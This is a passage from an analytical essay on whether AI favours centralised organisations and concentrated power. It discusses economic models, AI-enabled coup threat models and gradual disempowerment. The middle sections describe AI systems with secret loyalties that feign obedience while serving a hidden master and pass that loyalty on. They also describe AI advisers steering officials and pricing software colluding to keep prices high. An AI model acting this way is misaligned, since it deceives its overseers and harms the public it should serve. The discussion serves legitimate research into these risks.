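Moving the knowledge would achieve little if nobody at the centre had time to use it. Hayek had written of the need to use resources beyond "the span of the control of any one mind". Brynjolfsson and Hitzig therefore extend the model to N units, each with its own manager, and let headquarters process only K of them. Joint direction raises the value of effort only in the units that headquarters can process. Proposition 3 says that if the managers are all alike, central ownership produces more whenever

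λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)).

For a chain of ten cafés with α at 0.5, the second bracket is about 1.61. If headquarters can process only two cafés, N/K is 5 and the condition requires λ to exceed about 8.1, meaning that joint direction makes effort about eight times as valuable. If headquarters can process all ten, the condition requires λ to exceed only about 1.6. Like Proposition 1, this condition is sufficient but not necessary, so central ownership might still be better when λ is 5 and K is 2.

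Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect AI to raise K. By 2025 AI models could take in several hundred to a couple of thousand pages at once, and other software let them look up facts in far larger collections. Answers were becoming faster and cheaper. If K keeps up with N, the condition gets slightly easier to meet as the organisation grows. With α at 0.5, λ must exceed 2.5 for two units, 1.6 for ten, and just over 1.5 for a thousand. If K stays at 10 while N rises to 1,000, λ must exceed 150. In this model, an organisation whose headquarters can process everything therefore has no natural limit on its size. Dai reached the same conclusion by assuming loyal staff.

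The result depends on some strong assumptions. One is that λ stays the same however many units are run together, so the thousandth café gains as much from joint direction as the second. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also assume that a group made up of headquarters and some, but not all, of the managers gains from joint direction when headquarters owns the cafés, but not when the managers do. In a chain of ten, a manager's bargaining position depends mostly on such groups.

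Suppose instead that independent owners who work together through headquarters get the same gain. Following the same steps, with K equal to N, the condition becomes

λ > 1 + αN(N + 1)/2.

For two managers this is the same as Proposition 1, but for ten managers with α at 0.5, λ would have to exceed 28.5 rather than 1.6. Real franchises fall in between, since outlets with different owners often share a menu, suppliers and advertising. Cheaper processing helps the centre either way, but how much depends on how well separate owners can cooperate.

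That cooperation is likely to be harder without a centre. Ten units form 45 pairs, each of which may need its own agreement, whereas a headquarters needs only ten links. A headquarters can also enforce agreements better, because it can shut a unit out of the whole network, while one manager can withhold only one café's cooperation. AI agents that negotiate with little effort would reduce the headquarters' advantage too.

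### Knowledge that resists codifying

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that some knowledge will not move. People may still be better at reading faces and at judging rare cases that hardly appear in the data, such as an unusual disease on a medical scan. Peculiar personal tastes are also hard to predict. But these advantages last only as long as AI lacks the abilities in question, and Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect them to shrink. They wrote in the September 2025 draft that AI "shifts" the best place for control, but the published abstract is slightly more cautious and has "can shift" instead.

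Boettke and colleagues do not think that better AI would solve the problem. They draw on the philosopher Michael Polanyi to compare running a business to riding a bicycle, because good cyclists cannot write down what they do. Spotting that customers want something nobody sells is a skill of this sort. But an AI system can learn a skill from recordings without anybody writing it down, just as an apprentice learns by watching, so a skill that is hard to explain may still be possible to copy.

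Boettke and colleagues argue more convincingly that a planner cannot collect some knowledge in advance, because buying and selling creates it. For example, nobody knows how much floor space a family would give up for a dishwasher until the family has to choose between homes at real prices. This is a serious problem for a government that abolishes markets, but it matters much less to a growing firm, which can still sell to customers and look up what its inputs cost elsewhere. Even Lange's planners would have watched what shoppers bought. Only an organisation that had absorbed most of its suppliers and rivals would run short of outside prices.

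The economist Avi Goldfarb, in his published comment on the paper, *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, questions whether knowledge would move to the centre. He points out that much of the hard-to-explain knowledge in a franchise is at headquarters, in its marketing and supply chain, while manuals already cover much of the local work. If AI can copy what headquarters knows, a restaurant owner could forecast demand and manage stock without belonging to a chain.

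Brynjolfsson and Hitzig acknowledge this possibility, but maintain that central control still works better where joint direction matters a great deal. In their model, giving managers the skills of headquarters raises α. If α rises from 0.5 to 1 in the ten-café chain, and headquarters can process every café, the threshold for λ rises from about 1.6 to 2.2. AI that improves both managers and headquarters could therefore leave the balance between local and central control unchanged.

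Other limits on centralisation would remain even if AI made every decision. Signals take time to travel, and a drone in combat or a trading program may have only milliseconds to react. A rover on Mars has to act for itself because instructions from Earth take minutes to arrive. Contracts between machines would also be incomplete because nobody can list every situation in advance. A local AI agent might therefore need authority to decide when something unforeseen happens. Decision rights might then stay local without any person holding them.

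The law can also keep decisions from being centralised. Competition authorities can block mergers, privacy rules can stop a company from pooling its data, and licensing rules may require a human doctor or pilot to make certain decisions. People may insist on a human judge whatever the cost. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig still expect such cases to become a smaller part of the economy, though they think local decisions may have an advantage in turbulent periods. The conceptual paper *Artificial Intelligence and Job Design* (2026) also describes an uneven shift to the centre, weaker where hard-to-explain knowledge matters. In such work, an organisation might analyse its data centrally and leave local staff to apply the results.

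Brynjolfsson and Hitzig cite the growth of large retail chains and rising concentration in American industry as early evidence, but most of this happened before modern AI. The economist Daron Acemoglu also doubts that central control with AI would work well.

### Joint surplus and power

The three propositions compare *joint surplus*, which is what headquarters and the managers produce between them minus the cost of their efforts. They do not measure who controls whom. Suppose that central ownership raises the joint surplus from £100 million to £105 million a year, while the managers' share falls from £50 million to £20 million. By this standard central ownership is better. The managers would agree to it only if headquarters paid them at least £30 million a year for giving up their cafés, which it could afford. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig assume such an agreement, because the parties in their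 model choose the owner cooperatively.

A leader who can impose a decision may centralise even when this makes the business less productive. Headquarters would rather have £85 million out of £90 million than £50 million out of £100 million, so it may take over the cafés. Control can therefore move to the centre even where the condition for λ fails. It can also stay local where the condition holds, if managers who fear for their jobs keep what they know to themselves. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig discuss political power, including lobbying and control over what people read, but separately from the model. Goldfarb questions whether a model of one organisation supports conclusions about Hayek and socialism.

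Ownership is also an imperfect guide to who decides. According to *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (2026), organisation theorists have long recognised that information and the authority to decide can sit in different parts of an organisation. The economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole distinguished formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. A chain that owns all its cafés may approve whatever their managers propose. AI could reduce the managers' real authority without a change of ownership, by letting headquarters check proposals it used to accept on trust.

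The model also assumes that managers need a reward, and local ownership helps only by giving them a reason to make an effort. An intent-aligned AI manager would learn the neighbourhood's tastes without owning the café. If AI agents replaced the managers, the case for local ownership would rest on delay, unforeseen situations and the law, and α would matter much less. The propositions therefore apply best to organisations where people still do the local work.

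The model treats headquarters as a single actor that has one aim, makes one investment and processes K units at no extra cost. A real head office has its own layers of staff, and control loss and agency problems among them would reduce what the centre gains from local knowledge. Replacing these staff with AI agents would solve these problems only if the agents reported honestly and worked well together. A headquarters that used a thousand AI agents to read every café's records would still have to check whether the agents' summaries were true.

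## The argument that cheaper control lets a few people rule

A café chain that centralises too much earns less and may lose customers to a better-run rival. Governments face far less competition, and the main limit on rulers has been their need for other people's help. Several writers argue that advanced AI could remove this limit and let a small group take over a state and keep it.

### Why rulers have needed many people

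In March 1920, rebel troops marched into Berlin and declared Wolfgang Kapp, a right-wing official, chancellor of Germany. Most army commanders would not fire on them, and the elected government fled. But civil servants ignored Kapp's orders, the central bank refused him money, and a general strike cut off the city's trains, water and electricity. Kapp gave up after four days. He could not enforce his orders on thousands of officials and millions of workers.

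Dean Ball argues in *These Parchment Barriers* that political power has always depended on soldiers, police and officials supporting the state, and on taxpayers being willing to fund it. Ball, who works on OpenAI's Strategic Futures team, thinks that autonomous weapons may soon do the work of soldiers, and that software may do much of the work of officials. The state could then tax data centres instead of wages. People might still vote but have little influence, because rulers would no longer need their cooperation.

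*The Logic of Political Survival* (Bueno de Mesquita, Smith, Siverson and Morrow, 2003) builds a theory of government on this dependence. The *selectorate* is everybody who has some say in choosing the leader, and the *winning coalition* is the part of the selectorate whose support the leader needs to stay in office. The winning coalition is about half the voters in a simple democracy, and perhaps a few dozen officers in a military dictatorship. A leader with a small coalition can buy support with private rewards, such as contracts and houses. The same money would come to very little each if it were divided among millions of backers, so a leader who needs millions does better to spend it on things that everybody can use, such as roads and schools.

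A simplified version of their model, with private rewards only, shows what support costs. Suppose the selectorate has S members, the winning coalition has W, and the leader has a yearly budget R. A backer who stays loyal gets a reward v every year. A rival can tempt backers by sharing out the whole budget for one year, which gives each of them R/W. After that the rival would pay the same v as the old leader but choose a new coalition, and a backer who had switched sides would have only a W/S chance of a place in it. If backers value next year's reward at δ times this year's, with δ between 0 and 1, the leader can keep them all by spending

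R(1 − δ)/(1 − δW/S)

on rewards each year, and can keep the rest. The table shows the result for a selectorate of 10 million, a budget of £10 billion and a δ of 0.9.

| Backers the leader needs | Reward for each backer per year | Total cost of rewards per year |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000,000 | £364 | £1.8 billion |
| 100,000 | about £10,100 | £1.0 billion |
| 25 | £40 million | £1.0 billion |

If AI let a ruler stay in power with 100,000 backers instead of five million, doing so would cost a little over half as much. The ruler would also have less reason to pay for public services. A hospital programme is a cheap way to please five million people if each values it at more than £364, but a poor way to please 100,000 people who each expect £10,000.

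Cutting the coalition further, to 25 people, saves the ruler almost nothing, because a rival could also divide the budget among 25 people. The cost of the coalition disappears only if the ruler needs nobody. So AI that replaced nearly all of a ruler's helpers would leave a few very rich insiders whom the ruler still had to fear. Rule by one person would require machines that can do everything those insiders do.

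In the model, a ruler buys support, but the officials who defied Kapp were not trying to get a better offer. If people also refuse out of conscience and habit, a ruler who still needs a few thousand of them is less secure than the model implies.

Fear can also lead officers to support a coup. In *Seizing Power* (2014), the political scientist Naunihal Singh described military coups as *coordination games*, in which each person's best choice depends on what they expect the others to do. Most officers want to avoid fighting the rest of the army and ending up on the losing side. Suppose an officer expects 20 years in prison for joining a coup that fails and 10 years for resisting one that succeeds. Joining is then the safer choice if the officer thinks the coup has more than a two-in-three chance of succeeding, whatever they think of the plotters. Plotters therefore try to convince everyone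 that they have already won, and used to do this by capturing the radio station. Several coups have succeeded with only a few battalions because the plotters persuaded other forces not to intervene, according to *Extreme power concentration* (2025), a profile by the researcher Rose Hadshar for the careers charity 80,000 Hours.

Armed machines could follow orders without guessing who was going to win, so a leader they obeyed would not need to win over hesitant officers. But machines that obeyed only lawful orders would be harder to recruit for a coup than human officers, because no broadcast could frighten them into joining. Automating an army could therefore make coups easier or harder, depending on whose orders the machines obey.

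### Whom the machines obey

*AI-Enabled Coups* (April 2025), a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar for the research organisation Forethought, identifies three things that would make it easier for heads of government, military officials or the leaders of AI companies to seize power.

One way AI could concentrate power is by giving a single leader a loyal workforce. If a ministry replaces its staff with AI systems that follow the minister's instructions, each replacement removes somebody who could have refused an order, delayed it or told a journalist. This lowers the minister's enforcement costs and weakens everyone else's protection against the minister. It could happen openly. An army may well want machines that obey the chain of command, and 80,000 Hours warns that developers might train military systems to be loyal to a head of state rather than to the law.

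An intent-aligned system does what its principal intends. In a café chain it is clear who the principal is, but in a state this is the main point of dispute. It could be the president, the defence ministry or the constitution, which usually require the same thing but conflict in a coup.

Davidson and his co-authors also worry about *secret loyalties*, where an AI system appears to serve its official users but actually serves somebody else. 80,000 Hours compares such systems to human spies, and suggests that they could pass their loyalty on to later AI systems they help to build. The loyalty might then spread from one company into ministries and armed forces. The other two factors make control cheaper for the plotters, whereas a secret loyalty mainly makes it more expensive for everybody else, since a government would have to check whether its AI staff were really obedient. Copying helps both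 sides. A spymaster has to recruit human spies one at a time, and any of them may confess, while a million copies of one system would all keep the secret. But an inspector who found the loyalty in one copy would have reason to suspect all the others.

The remaining factor is exclusive access to the most capable AI. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and 80,000 Hours points out that any group attempting something that large has had to convince its workers that it was at least acceptable. A group with a large AI workforce could skip this step, and if nobody else had AI as good, it would meet little resistance.

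Cotra (2026), in *Could a company overpower nations?*, explains how a company might get so far ahead. In June 2026 the leading AI companies were within a few months of one another. If AI greatly sped up AI research, a lead of a few months would become a much larger lead in ability. A company three months ahead has a 19 percent advantage if some measure of ability doubles every year, and an eightfold advantage if it doubles every month.

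Cotra worries that the police and the army might then depend on the leading company's AI to defend them against the same AI. If the company had trained it to obey the chief executive, the government would in effect be employing double agents. The company could also keep its best systems to itself and use them to develop weapons that threatened the army. *AI-Enabled Coups* describes both dangers, and the second would worsen the first, because a government without comparable AI would find it hard to detect a secret loyalty.

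Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, made a similar case in the essay *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026). Autocrats today need people to carry out their repression, and there are often limits to how cruel those people will be. AI systems might have no such limits. Amodei was most concerned about the Chinese Communist Party, but also about democracies, because weapons and surveillance tools that need only a few operators could get around the safeguards that stop an army from turning on its own citizens. The essay also lists AI companies as possible culprits. Amodei told CBS in September 2026 that a single government could abuse the technology as easily as a single company, and suggested some form of joint oversight by elected governments. *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* (2026), which quotes the interview, objects that voters never had a say in whether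 to build such AI.

80,000 Hours notes that democracies rarely slide all the way into dictatorship and that mature ones almost never have coups. This record offers some reassurance, but it is hard to know how much, because every one of those democracies relied on human soldiers and officials. If the record mainly reflects the difficulty of getting so many people to cooperate to seize power, it is very little evidence about a world with AI. But it may also reflect a widespread belief that elected governments are the rightful ones. The record should partly carry over if that belief was the main reason, since the few people in charge of an automated army might share it.

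### Wealth and public understanding

No single institution makes all the important decisions, so taking over a government would not give anybody control of the world. 80,000 Hours therefore considers two other developments alongside power grabs. *Economic forces* could make some people so rich that they could ignore existing institutions or buy influence over them. *Epistemic interference* means that most people lose the ability to understand what is happening and to act together in their own interests. Experts disagree about which of these matters most, but each could make the others more likely. For example, great wealth can pay for a power grab, and people who do not understand what is happening are less likely to resist one.

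The economic argument is that AI could weaken governments' incentive to look after people. Healthy, educated workers pay more tax and are less likely to rebel, so even a cynical government has some reason to provide schools and clinics. If AI did most of the work and a few AI companies paid most of the tax, this reason would largely disappear. Elections might continue. In an 80,000 Hours interview, Hadshar described a future in which voters pick whichever candidate promises the most generous payments, and are content because they are getting richer. In that future, a small group of oligarchs decides on foreign policy and investment, and shapes what people believe.

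Oil-rich states provide a rough test, since their governments can rely on oil revenue instead of heavy taxes. The political scientist Michael Ross found in 2001 that countries dependent on oil exports tend to be less democratic. But when Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo compared countries with their own past in 2011, they found that rising oil income did not generally make them less democratic. Norway has been a democracy since before it found oil, so a government that no longer needs its citizens' taxes may keep treating them well if its institutions are already strong. But Norway still needs its citizens as soldiers and officials. It would not if AI could do their work, so the comparison probably understates the danger.

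The profile illustrates epistemic interference with an invented company, Apex AI, which supplies the computer systems and AI advisers for a US government council. When the president proposes to block a merger that would give Apex control of 60 percent of the computing power behind American AI, the council's economic models forecast collapse and a Chinese victory, and the proposal fails. Citizens who ask their own AI advisers about the merger hear persuasive arguments for it, because those advisers run on models from the two merging companies. By 2035 Apex's executives could seize the council outright but don't need to. The story is fictional and depends on AI systems that nobody else can check, but it shows that a group could gain control through the advice officials rely on, even if every official stays in post and acts in good faith.

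### How likely a takeover is

*Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026), published in Forethought's newsletter in November 2026, estimates a chance of about 23 percent that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future. The estimate assumes that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person, arrives this century, and that AI systems reliably do what the people controlling them intend.

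Most of the 23 percent involves a head of government. In one of the two largest routes, an autocracy overtakes the democracies in AI. Its ruler already commands an obedient state, so the main obstacle is other countries. In the other, the head of a democratic government allies with a leading AI company. This could lower the cost of control, because the head of government has legal authority and an army but depends on officials who may object, while the company can offer a workforce that will not.

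Routes led by the head of an AI company add up to only about 8 percent, mainly because the company's own government would probably notice its growing power and could step in. Cotra's argument casts doubt on both points. A company that kept its best AI to itself might not look dangerous until late, and a government whose police and army relied on the company's systems might no longer be able to step in. But governments have reason to act before they become so dependent. Linch, a commenter on Cotra's essay, thought it much more likely that governments would partly or fully nationalise AI companies and control what their systems aim for. That would prevent the takeover Cotra fears but make it easier for a head of government to seize power.

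The figures have wide ranges and rest largely on judgement, combining nonplus's overall impressions with a simple model whose inputs are more detailed impressions. Such estimates are sensitive to small changes in their inputs. If a route depends on four events, each with a 50 percent chance given the ones before, its probability is about 6 percent, but at 60 percent for each event it is 13 percent. The 23 percent is conditional on aligned superintelligence arriving this century, so somebody who gave that even odds would put the chance of both at about 12 percent. The limit of 25 people also leaves out some bad outcomes, such as rule by a party committee of forty or by a few thousand owners of AI companies. The estimate is more useful as a reasoned argument that governments are the likelier source of danger than as a measurement of how large the danger is.

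### Why such rule might last

*Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* uses the term only for cases where a small group severely disempowers most people and the arrangement becomes entrenched and self-reinforcing. Past dictatorships have often lasted for decades, but rulers die, their heirs want different things, soldiers mutiny and other countries invade.

In the selectorate model, backers who think the ruler is seriously ill will not count on next year's reward, so the ruler has to pay them more now. If δ falls from 0.9 to 0.5, a ruler with a small coalition has to spend half the budget on rewards instead of a tenth. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith have argued that this is why allies so often desert rulers who fall ill.

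Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued in *AGI and Lock-In* (2022) that AI as capable as people could remove nearly all of these causes of change. Software does not age, and an institution can store digital copies of its goals and check them against one another. Suppose it keeps three copies, and each copy has a one-in-a-million chance per year of an error at any given point in the data. If a computer compares the copies every year and goes with the majority, an error gets through only when two copies fail at the same point in the same year, which has a chance of about three in a trillion. More copies reduce the chance further.

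The institution would also need its staff to keep pursuing its goals, and for this the argument relied on AI systems being aligned. The institution could test new systems against old ones, and restart its original systems whenever there was doubt about what the founders had meant. AI police could put down rebellions. If one power dominated the world, or several powers agreed to uphold the same arrangement, no outside power would be left to invade. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman concluded that such an institution could pursue its goals for at least millions of years, and plausibly trillions.

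Keeping a goal unchanged is easier than applying it. A founder's instructions from 2040 would not cover most of the choices that arise a thousand years later, and an AI system that filled the gaps would be making decisions that the founder never made. Rulers might also change their minds during their lifetimes. Hanson's objection to Shulman's earlier work applies here, because systems that never change their aims may also be slow to learn. A regime with no rivals could survive learning slowly, but one with competitors might have to choose between staying the same and keeping up.

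A democracy that feared a coup could use the same methods to protect its constitution. These methods make the first takeover matter more, because opponents may no longer get a second chance when a dictator dies.

### Losing influence when nobody seizes power

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, start from the same premise as Ball and Hadshar but describe a future in which nobody carries out a coup. They argue that economies, states and cultures have served people reasonably well only because they needed people to take part. People control these systems explicitly, for example by voting and choosing what to buy, and implicitly, because a company without workers or a state without taxpayers cannot function. As AI gets better at each kind of work, people's implicit control weakens, and then their explicit control does too.

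Ordinary decisions are enough to cause this. A bank replaces its loan officers because its competitors have done so and now lend more cheaply. The regulator then has to use AI to follow what the banks are doing. As wages fall, the government comes to depend on taxes from AI profits and listens more closely to the companies that pay them. Those companies spend some of their profits persuading the public that replacing people is good, which makes the next round of replacement easier. Kulveit and colleagues think that people would struggle to stop this even if they noticed it, because the companies that gain from replacing workers would put pressure on any law or custom that protected jobs. Decision-makers who refused to replace people would lose their places to others who were willing to.

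The claim that institutions have served people only because the institutions needed them seems too strong. Rich countries pay pensions to retired people and care for severely disabled people, though both groups contribute little to the economy. But pensioners vote, and both groups have relatives who work, so these examples do not show what would happen to a whole population that nobody needed.

The accounts differ on how much freedom cheaper control would give the people at the top. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, it gives a leader more, because nobody can refuse an order. In Kulveit and colleagues' account, every chief executive may have a perfectly obedient workforce but hardly any choice about how to use it, because a company that ignores its AI's advice goes out of business. If power means being able to make decisions that others must live with, such an executive has less of it than the size of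 the company suggests. Hadshar's account falls between the two. A few oligarchs end up making the decisions, but Qureshi, who interviewed Hadshar in December 2025, reports that Hadshar is concerned about gradual change as well as deliberate power grabs.

Which outcome is more likely depends largely on how much competition remains. If one company or government pulls far ahead, it can ignore the pressures that Kulveit and colleagues describe, and the dangers are takeover and lock-in. If many companies and countries stay roughly level, no group can easily dominate, but each has to keep replacing people with AI to avoid falling behind. Measures against one danger may therefore make the other worse. Cotra sees a similar conflict in keeping several AI companies level, since a closer race leaves each less time to make its systems safe.

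## The arguments that AI will not favour the centre

Competition may push organisations to adopt AI without making them larger. A leader can pay outsiders to do work instead of assigning it to staff, and AI may make outsiders cheaper to deal with. Some economists and technologists therefore expect many companies to shrink. Others think that certain decisions will still need a person, so leaders will need more than a handful of people. Each argument would hold even if the other were wrong.

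### Buying instead of managing

Suppose a furniture company delivers its tables in its own vans. Scheduling and supervising the drivers costs £10 per delivery. Finding a haulier, agreeing terms and chasing late deliveries would cost £12, so the company keeps its vans. AI then makes both options cheaper. If the cost of managing drivers falls to £4 and the cost of using a haulier falls to £3, the company hires the haulier. If they fall to £2 and £5, it keeps the vans. Both costs fall by more than half in either case, so knowing that AI makes organising cheaper is not enough to predict the company's size. Coase made this point about the telephone in 1937, and it applies to every task a company performs.

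The example leaves out the cost of the delivery itself. Suppose delivery costs £50 in the company's own vans, while a haulier with fuller vans charges £49. Adding £10 for supervising drivers and £12 for dealing with the haulier brings the totals to £60 and £61, so the company still uses its own vans. If AI cuts both of these added costs by 90 percent, the totals become £51 and £50.20, and the company switches to the haulier. As these costs shrink, the choice depends more on who can do the work most cheaply. That helps specialists, but it would also help a large company whose size or superior AI made it the cheapest producer.

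### Firms without a head

Klein and Wieczorek expect specialists to win in only some industries. In their *headless firm*, a customer or manager describes a task in ordinary language, and software passes it through a thin layer of shared technical standards to competing AI agents, each very good at one kind of work. The standards and checks replace much of the coordination that managers used to do.

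The idea responds to companies' earlier attempts to break their software into separate services that they could swap at will. Maintaining the connections between the services often cost more than the flexibility was worth. If each of 40 services connects directly to all the others, there are 780 connections, and adding another service means building 40 more. If every service follows one shared standard, there are 40 connections, and a new service needs only one. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig counted the same saving in links as an advantage of having a headquarters, but a shared standard would give it to separate firms.

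Somebody still has to check the work. For a task that involves k suppliers, Klein and Wieczorek put the cost of checking at

b·k^g + d·q·k².

The first part is the cost of testing each supplier's work. They assume that g is below 1 because the same tests can be used for many tasks. The second part is the cost of checking that the suppliers' results agree, and q is the fraction of suppliers for which this matters. Suppose b and d are both £1 and g is 0.5. If no results have to agree, q is 0, and checking costs £2 with four suppliers and £5 with 25. If q is 0.1, checking costs £3.60 with four suppliers and £67.50 with 25.

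A market of specialists therefore suits work whose parts a customer can check separately, such as research or sorting customer complaints. Klein and Wieczorek expect work like a bank's ledger, where every entry has to agree with the rest, to stay in one system. They also argue that the market breaks down if q grows in proportion to the number of suppliers in it. But q is a fraction and cannot exceed 1, so it could not grow that way for long. The formula suggests the market could fail for a simpler reason, if typical tasks need many suppliers whose work has to agree. Klein and Wieczorek do not measure how often tasks do, and leave that to later research.

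Their prediction about firm size depends on how fast knowledge goes out of date. Suppose that keeping up with the rules in some field costs a company £200,000 a year if it does the work alone. A specialist with 40 clients can charge each of them £5,000, saving each £195,000. In a field that changes a tenth as fast, the company would pay £20,000 alone or £500 through the specialist, a saving of £19,500. If dealing with the specialist costs £30,000 a year more than managing its own staff, the company hires the specialist in the fast-changing field and does the work itself in the slow one.

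Klein and Wieczorek expect small specialists to gain ground in fields such as law, medicine and software, provided customers can change their main record-keeping systems cheaply and suppliers can agree on standards. They think firms may merge where knowledge is stable, equipment is expensive or a product becomes more useful as more people join. They also expect large companies to produce as much as before with fewer employees. A fall in average company headcount would therefore not show that large companies had lost ground.

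AI complicates this argument because it can also read new rules. If AI cut the cost of keeping up tenfold and left the cost of dealing with outsiders unchanged, the fast-moving field in the example would look like the slow one, and the company would do the work itself. Klein and Wieczorek accept that AI lowers control costs inside firms too, but reply that large organisations will still suffer from complexity, subordinates with other aims and the difficulty of moving local knowledge. Dai, Patel, and Brynjolfsson and Hitzig argue that AI will shrink these problems, so Klein and Wieczorek are assuming much of what is in dispute.

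There is also little evidence for the headless firm. Klein and Wieczorek cite early reports that developers can connect new tools quickly through the Model Context Protocol, a shared standard for linking AI systems to other software. They propose testing whether the cost of adding a supplier stays constant as a network grows and whether the cost of coordination per task stays roughly stable, but they have run neither test. They disclose that they founded a company that builds software for this kind of organisation.

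### AI agents that shop and bargain

Organisations would need cheap ways to find suppliers and make deals if they were to buy more from outside and manage less work themselves. In *The Coasean Singularity?* (2025), the economist Peyman Shahidi and colleagues consider what would happen if AI agents searched, negotiated and signed contracts for people at very little cost. They expect savings but also new obstacles, such as sellers being swamped with automated enquiries, and reach no conclusion about the overall effect.

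Hadfield and Koh also expect agents that compare products and check prices to make markets work more smoothly. This could help a small workshop, since an agent might find it among thousands of sellers even without a famous brand. But an agent may misjudge what its user wants. Hadfield and Koh describe a model by the economist Annie Liang in which people send out software "clones" to look for a partner. The clones can search an unlimited population, but each represents its owner slightly inaccurately. If a good match depends on enough different qualities, a person does better by meeting just two candidates face to face. A company looking for a routine supplier of paper would lose little from this problem, but one choosing a design studio might lose a lot and prefer to employ designers it already knows.

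Mistakes also matter more if agents share them. Errors by shoppers' agents roughly cancel out when they go in different directions, but if most of the agents favour the same marketplace, prices no longer reflect what people want. Hayek's argument relies on prices to coordinate people without a planner.

Agents may also fail to reach deals that would benefit both sides. Suppose a job is worth £100 to the buyer and costs the seller £80, so a deal creates £20 for them to share. If each side instructs its agent to refuse anything less than £15 of this gain, the agents will never agree. Hadfield and Koh warn that people who can choose their agents' preferences freely may all choose stubborn ones and lose the gains from trade. Pricing programs have also learned in experiments to keep prices high together, and there is evidence of this from German petrol stations, which introduced pricing software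 in 2017. A hundred small sellers whose agents did this would look to a buyer much like one large seller.

The more ambitious proposal is that bargaining could replace some of the work of governments. Coase argued in a later paper, *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960), that if bargaining cost nothing, people affected by a nuisance could settle it among themselves. Suppose a bakery makes £9,000 a year from running noisy ovens at night, and the noise costs 300 neighbouring households £40 each, a total of £12,000. If the bakery has the right to make noise, the neighbours could pay it £10,000 to stop, and everybody would be better off. If the neighbours have a right to quiet, the bakery could not afford to buy them out, so the ovens would be quiet at night in either case.

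In practice, arranging such a deal might take £25 worth of each household's time. The total cost of £7,500 would exceed the £3,000 gain, so nobody tries, and the neighbours ask the council for a rule. If AI agents could negotiate for £2 per household, the total would fall to £600 and the deal would be worth making. In the essay *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* (2025), Séb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, argued more generally that agents could settle many conflicts that now call for uniform rules, while the state would still define people's rights and enforce agreements.

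Even when negotiating takes little time and effort, each household would like the others to pay and has a reason to understate how much the noise bothers it. The economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that when a buyer and a seller each keep their valuation private, no voluntary procedure can in general secure every worthwhile trade without an outside subsidy. Software may help with the unwillingness to pay, because an agent can commit to contribute only if enough others do. Hadfield and Koh describe models in which agents that can read one another's programs cooperate where strangers would not. But an agent cannot make its owner reveal how much the noise bothers them.

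Who pays also depends on the rights people start with. If the law gives the neighbours a right to quiet, they get quiet nights free. If it does not, they pay at least £30 each. A government that left the bargaining to AI agents would still decide who pays, because it would set those initial rights.

### Who runs the marketplace

AI agents might also create markets with powerful organisations at their centre. *Redrawing the AI Map* (Hydari and Muzaffar, 2026) studies *orchestrators*, AI systems that take a request, choose suppliers and assemble their work. The company that owns an orchestrator decides which suppliers customers see, how to rank them and when to replace a supplier's service with its own. A small firm can connect to the system freely and still depend on that company for all its customers. Many specialists might then replace a few large employers without gaining much independence.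 Klein and Wieczorek acknowledge a similar risk, that the companies supplying AI models and computers could become dominant while the firms that use them break up.

Coase's measure of size would not capture this kind of power. The owner of the orchestrator organises few transactions for itself, but it could put a supplier out of business through its rankings. Its control costs would also be low, because it need not monitor how suppliers work if it can stop sending them customers.

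The economist Daron Acemoglu has defended decentralisation but doubts that AI will bring it about. In an article on whether AI could make central planning work, Acemoglu (2023) objected that even a planner with perfect information might use it badly. Stalin knew enough about Ukraine in the early 1930s, but he used that knowledge to take as much grain as possible, and five million people died in the famine that followed. Better calculation would not have saved them, because the problem was Stalin's aims and the fact that nobody could stop him. This objection applies to any argument that judges central control only by how much it produces.

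Acemoglu also repeated Hayek's point about adapting to change. This objection is weaker against the AI systems that Brynjolfsson and Hitzig describe, because those systems would keep receiving new records from every branch. But Acemoglu thought that private companies posed a deeper problem for Hayek. In 2023 Google and Microsoft led the development of AI, and Acemoglu feared that much of humanity would get its information from the same model. More companies compete now, and people can run open-weight models, whose parameters anybody can download. Still, a market in which most buyers consult one of a few models depends less on scattered local judgement than it appears to. Acemoglu concluded that keeping economies decentralised might require regulation, which Hayek's followers usually oppose.

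### Decisions that need a person

Even if firms stay large, they may still need many managers. In Farach's model, which caps the span of control, each subordinate takes a share c of the manager's time:

c = f + (c₀ − f)/(1 + γK).

The share before the firm adopts AI is c₀. K is the amount of AI the firm has for coordination, and γ is how effectively each unit cuts routine work. The floor, f, is the share that goes to decisions AI cannot take over, and the span is 1/c.

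The table shows how the span changes as the firm adds AI, given a starting share of 10 percent, with and without a floor of 2 percent.

| AI for coordination (γK) | Time per subordinate, 2% floor | Span, 2% floor | Span, no floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 6% | 17 | 20 |
| 9 | 2.8% | 36 | 100 |
| 99 | 2.08% | 48 | 1,000 |
| 999 | 2.008% | just under 50 | 10,000 |

The first units of AI widen managers' spans nearly as much with a floor as without one, so a firm whose spans doubled would learn little about whether a floor existed. The difference becomes large with more AI. With a 2 percent floor, an organisation with a million workers always needs at least 20,409 managers, including the leader. Without a floor it would need 1,001 when γK is 99, and 101 when γK is 999. A ruler who needed 20,000 managers would still depend, as Kapp did, on people who could refuse.

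The floor sets a minimum number of people needed to run an organisation of a given size, but it does not limit that size. A company with a million workers could double in size by hiring another 20,000 or so managers. The new managers would add some control loss and would have to be worth their pay, but the formula allows this. The floor also has to apply to each subordinate. A budget that takes a manager three weeks a year, whether for 20 people or 200, does not by itself cap the span.

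Farach's floor covers decisions with serious consequences that nobody can easily try out first. A software team choosing between two designs may be able to have AI agents build both and keep the better one, so the choice depends on computing power rather than judgement. An editor, however, cannot publish a contested story just to see whether the newspaper gets sued. As AI makes experiments easier, people will be able to test some decisions that they now have to judge in advance, and the floor will fall.

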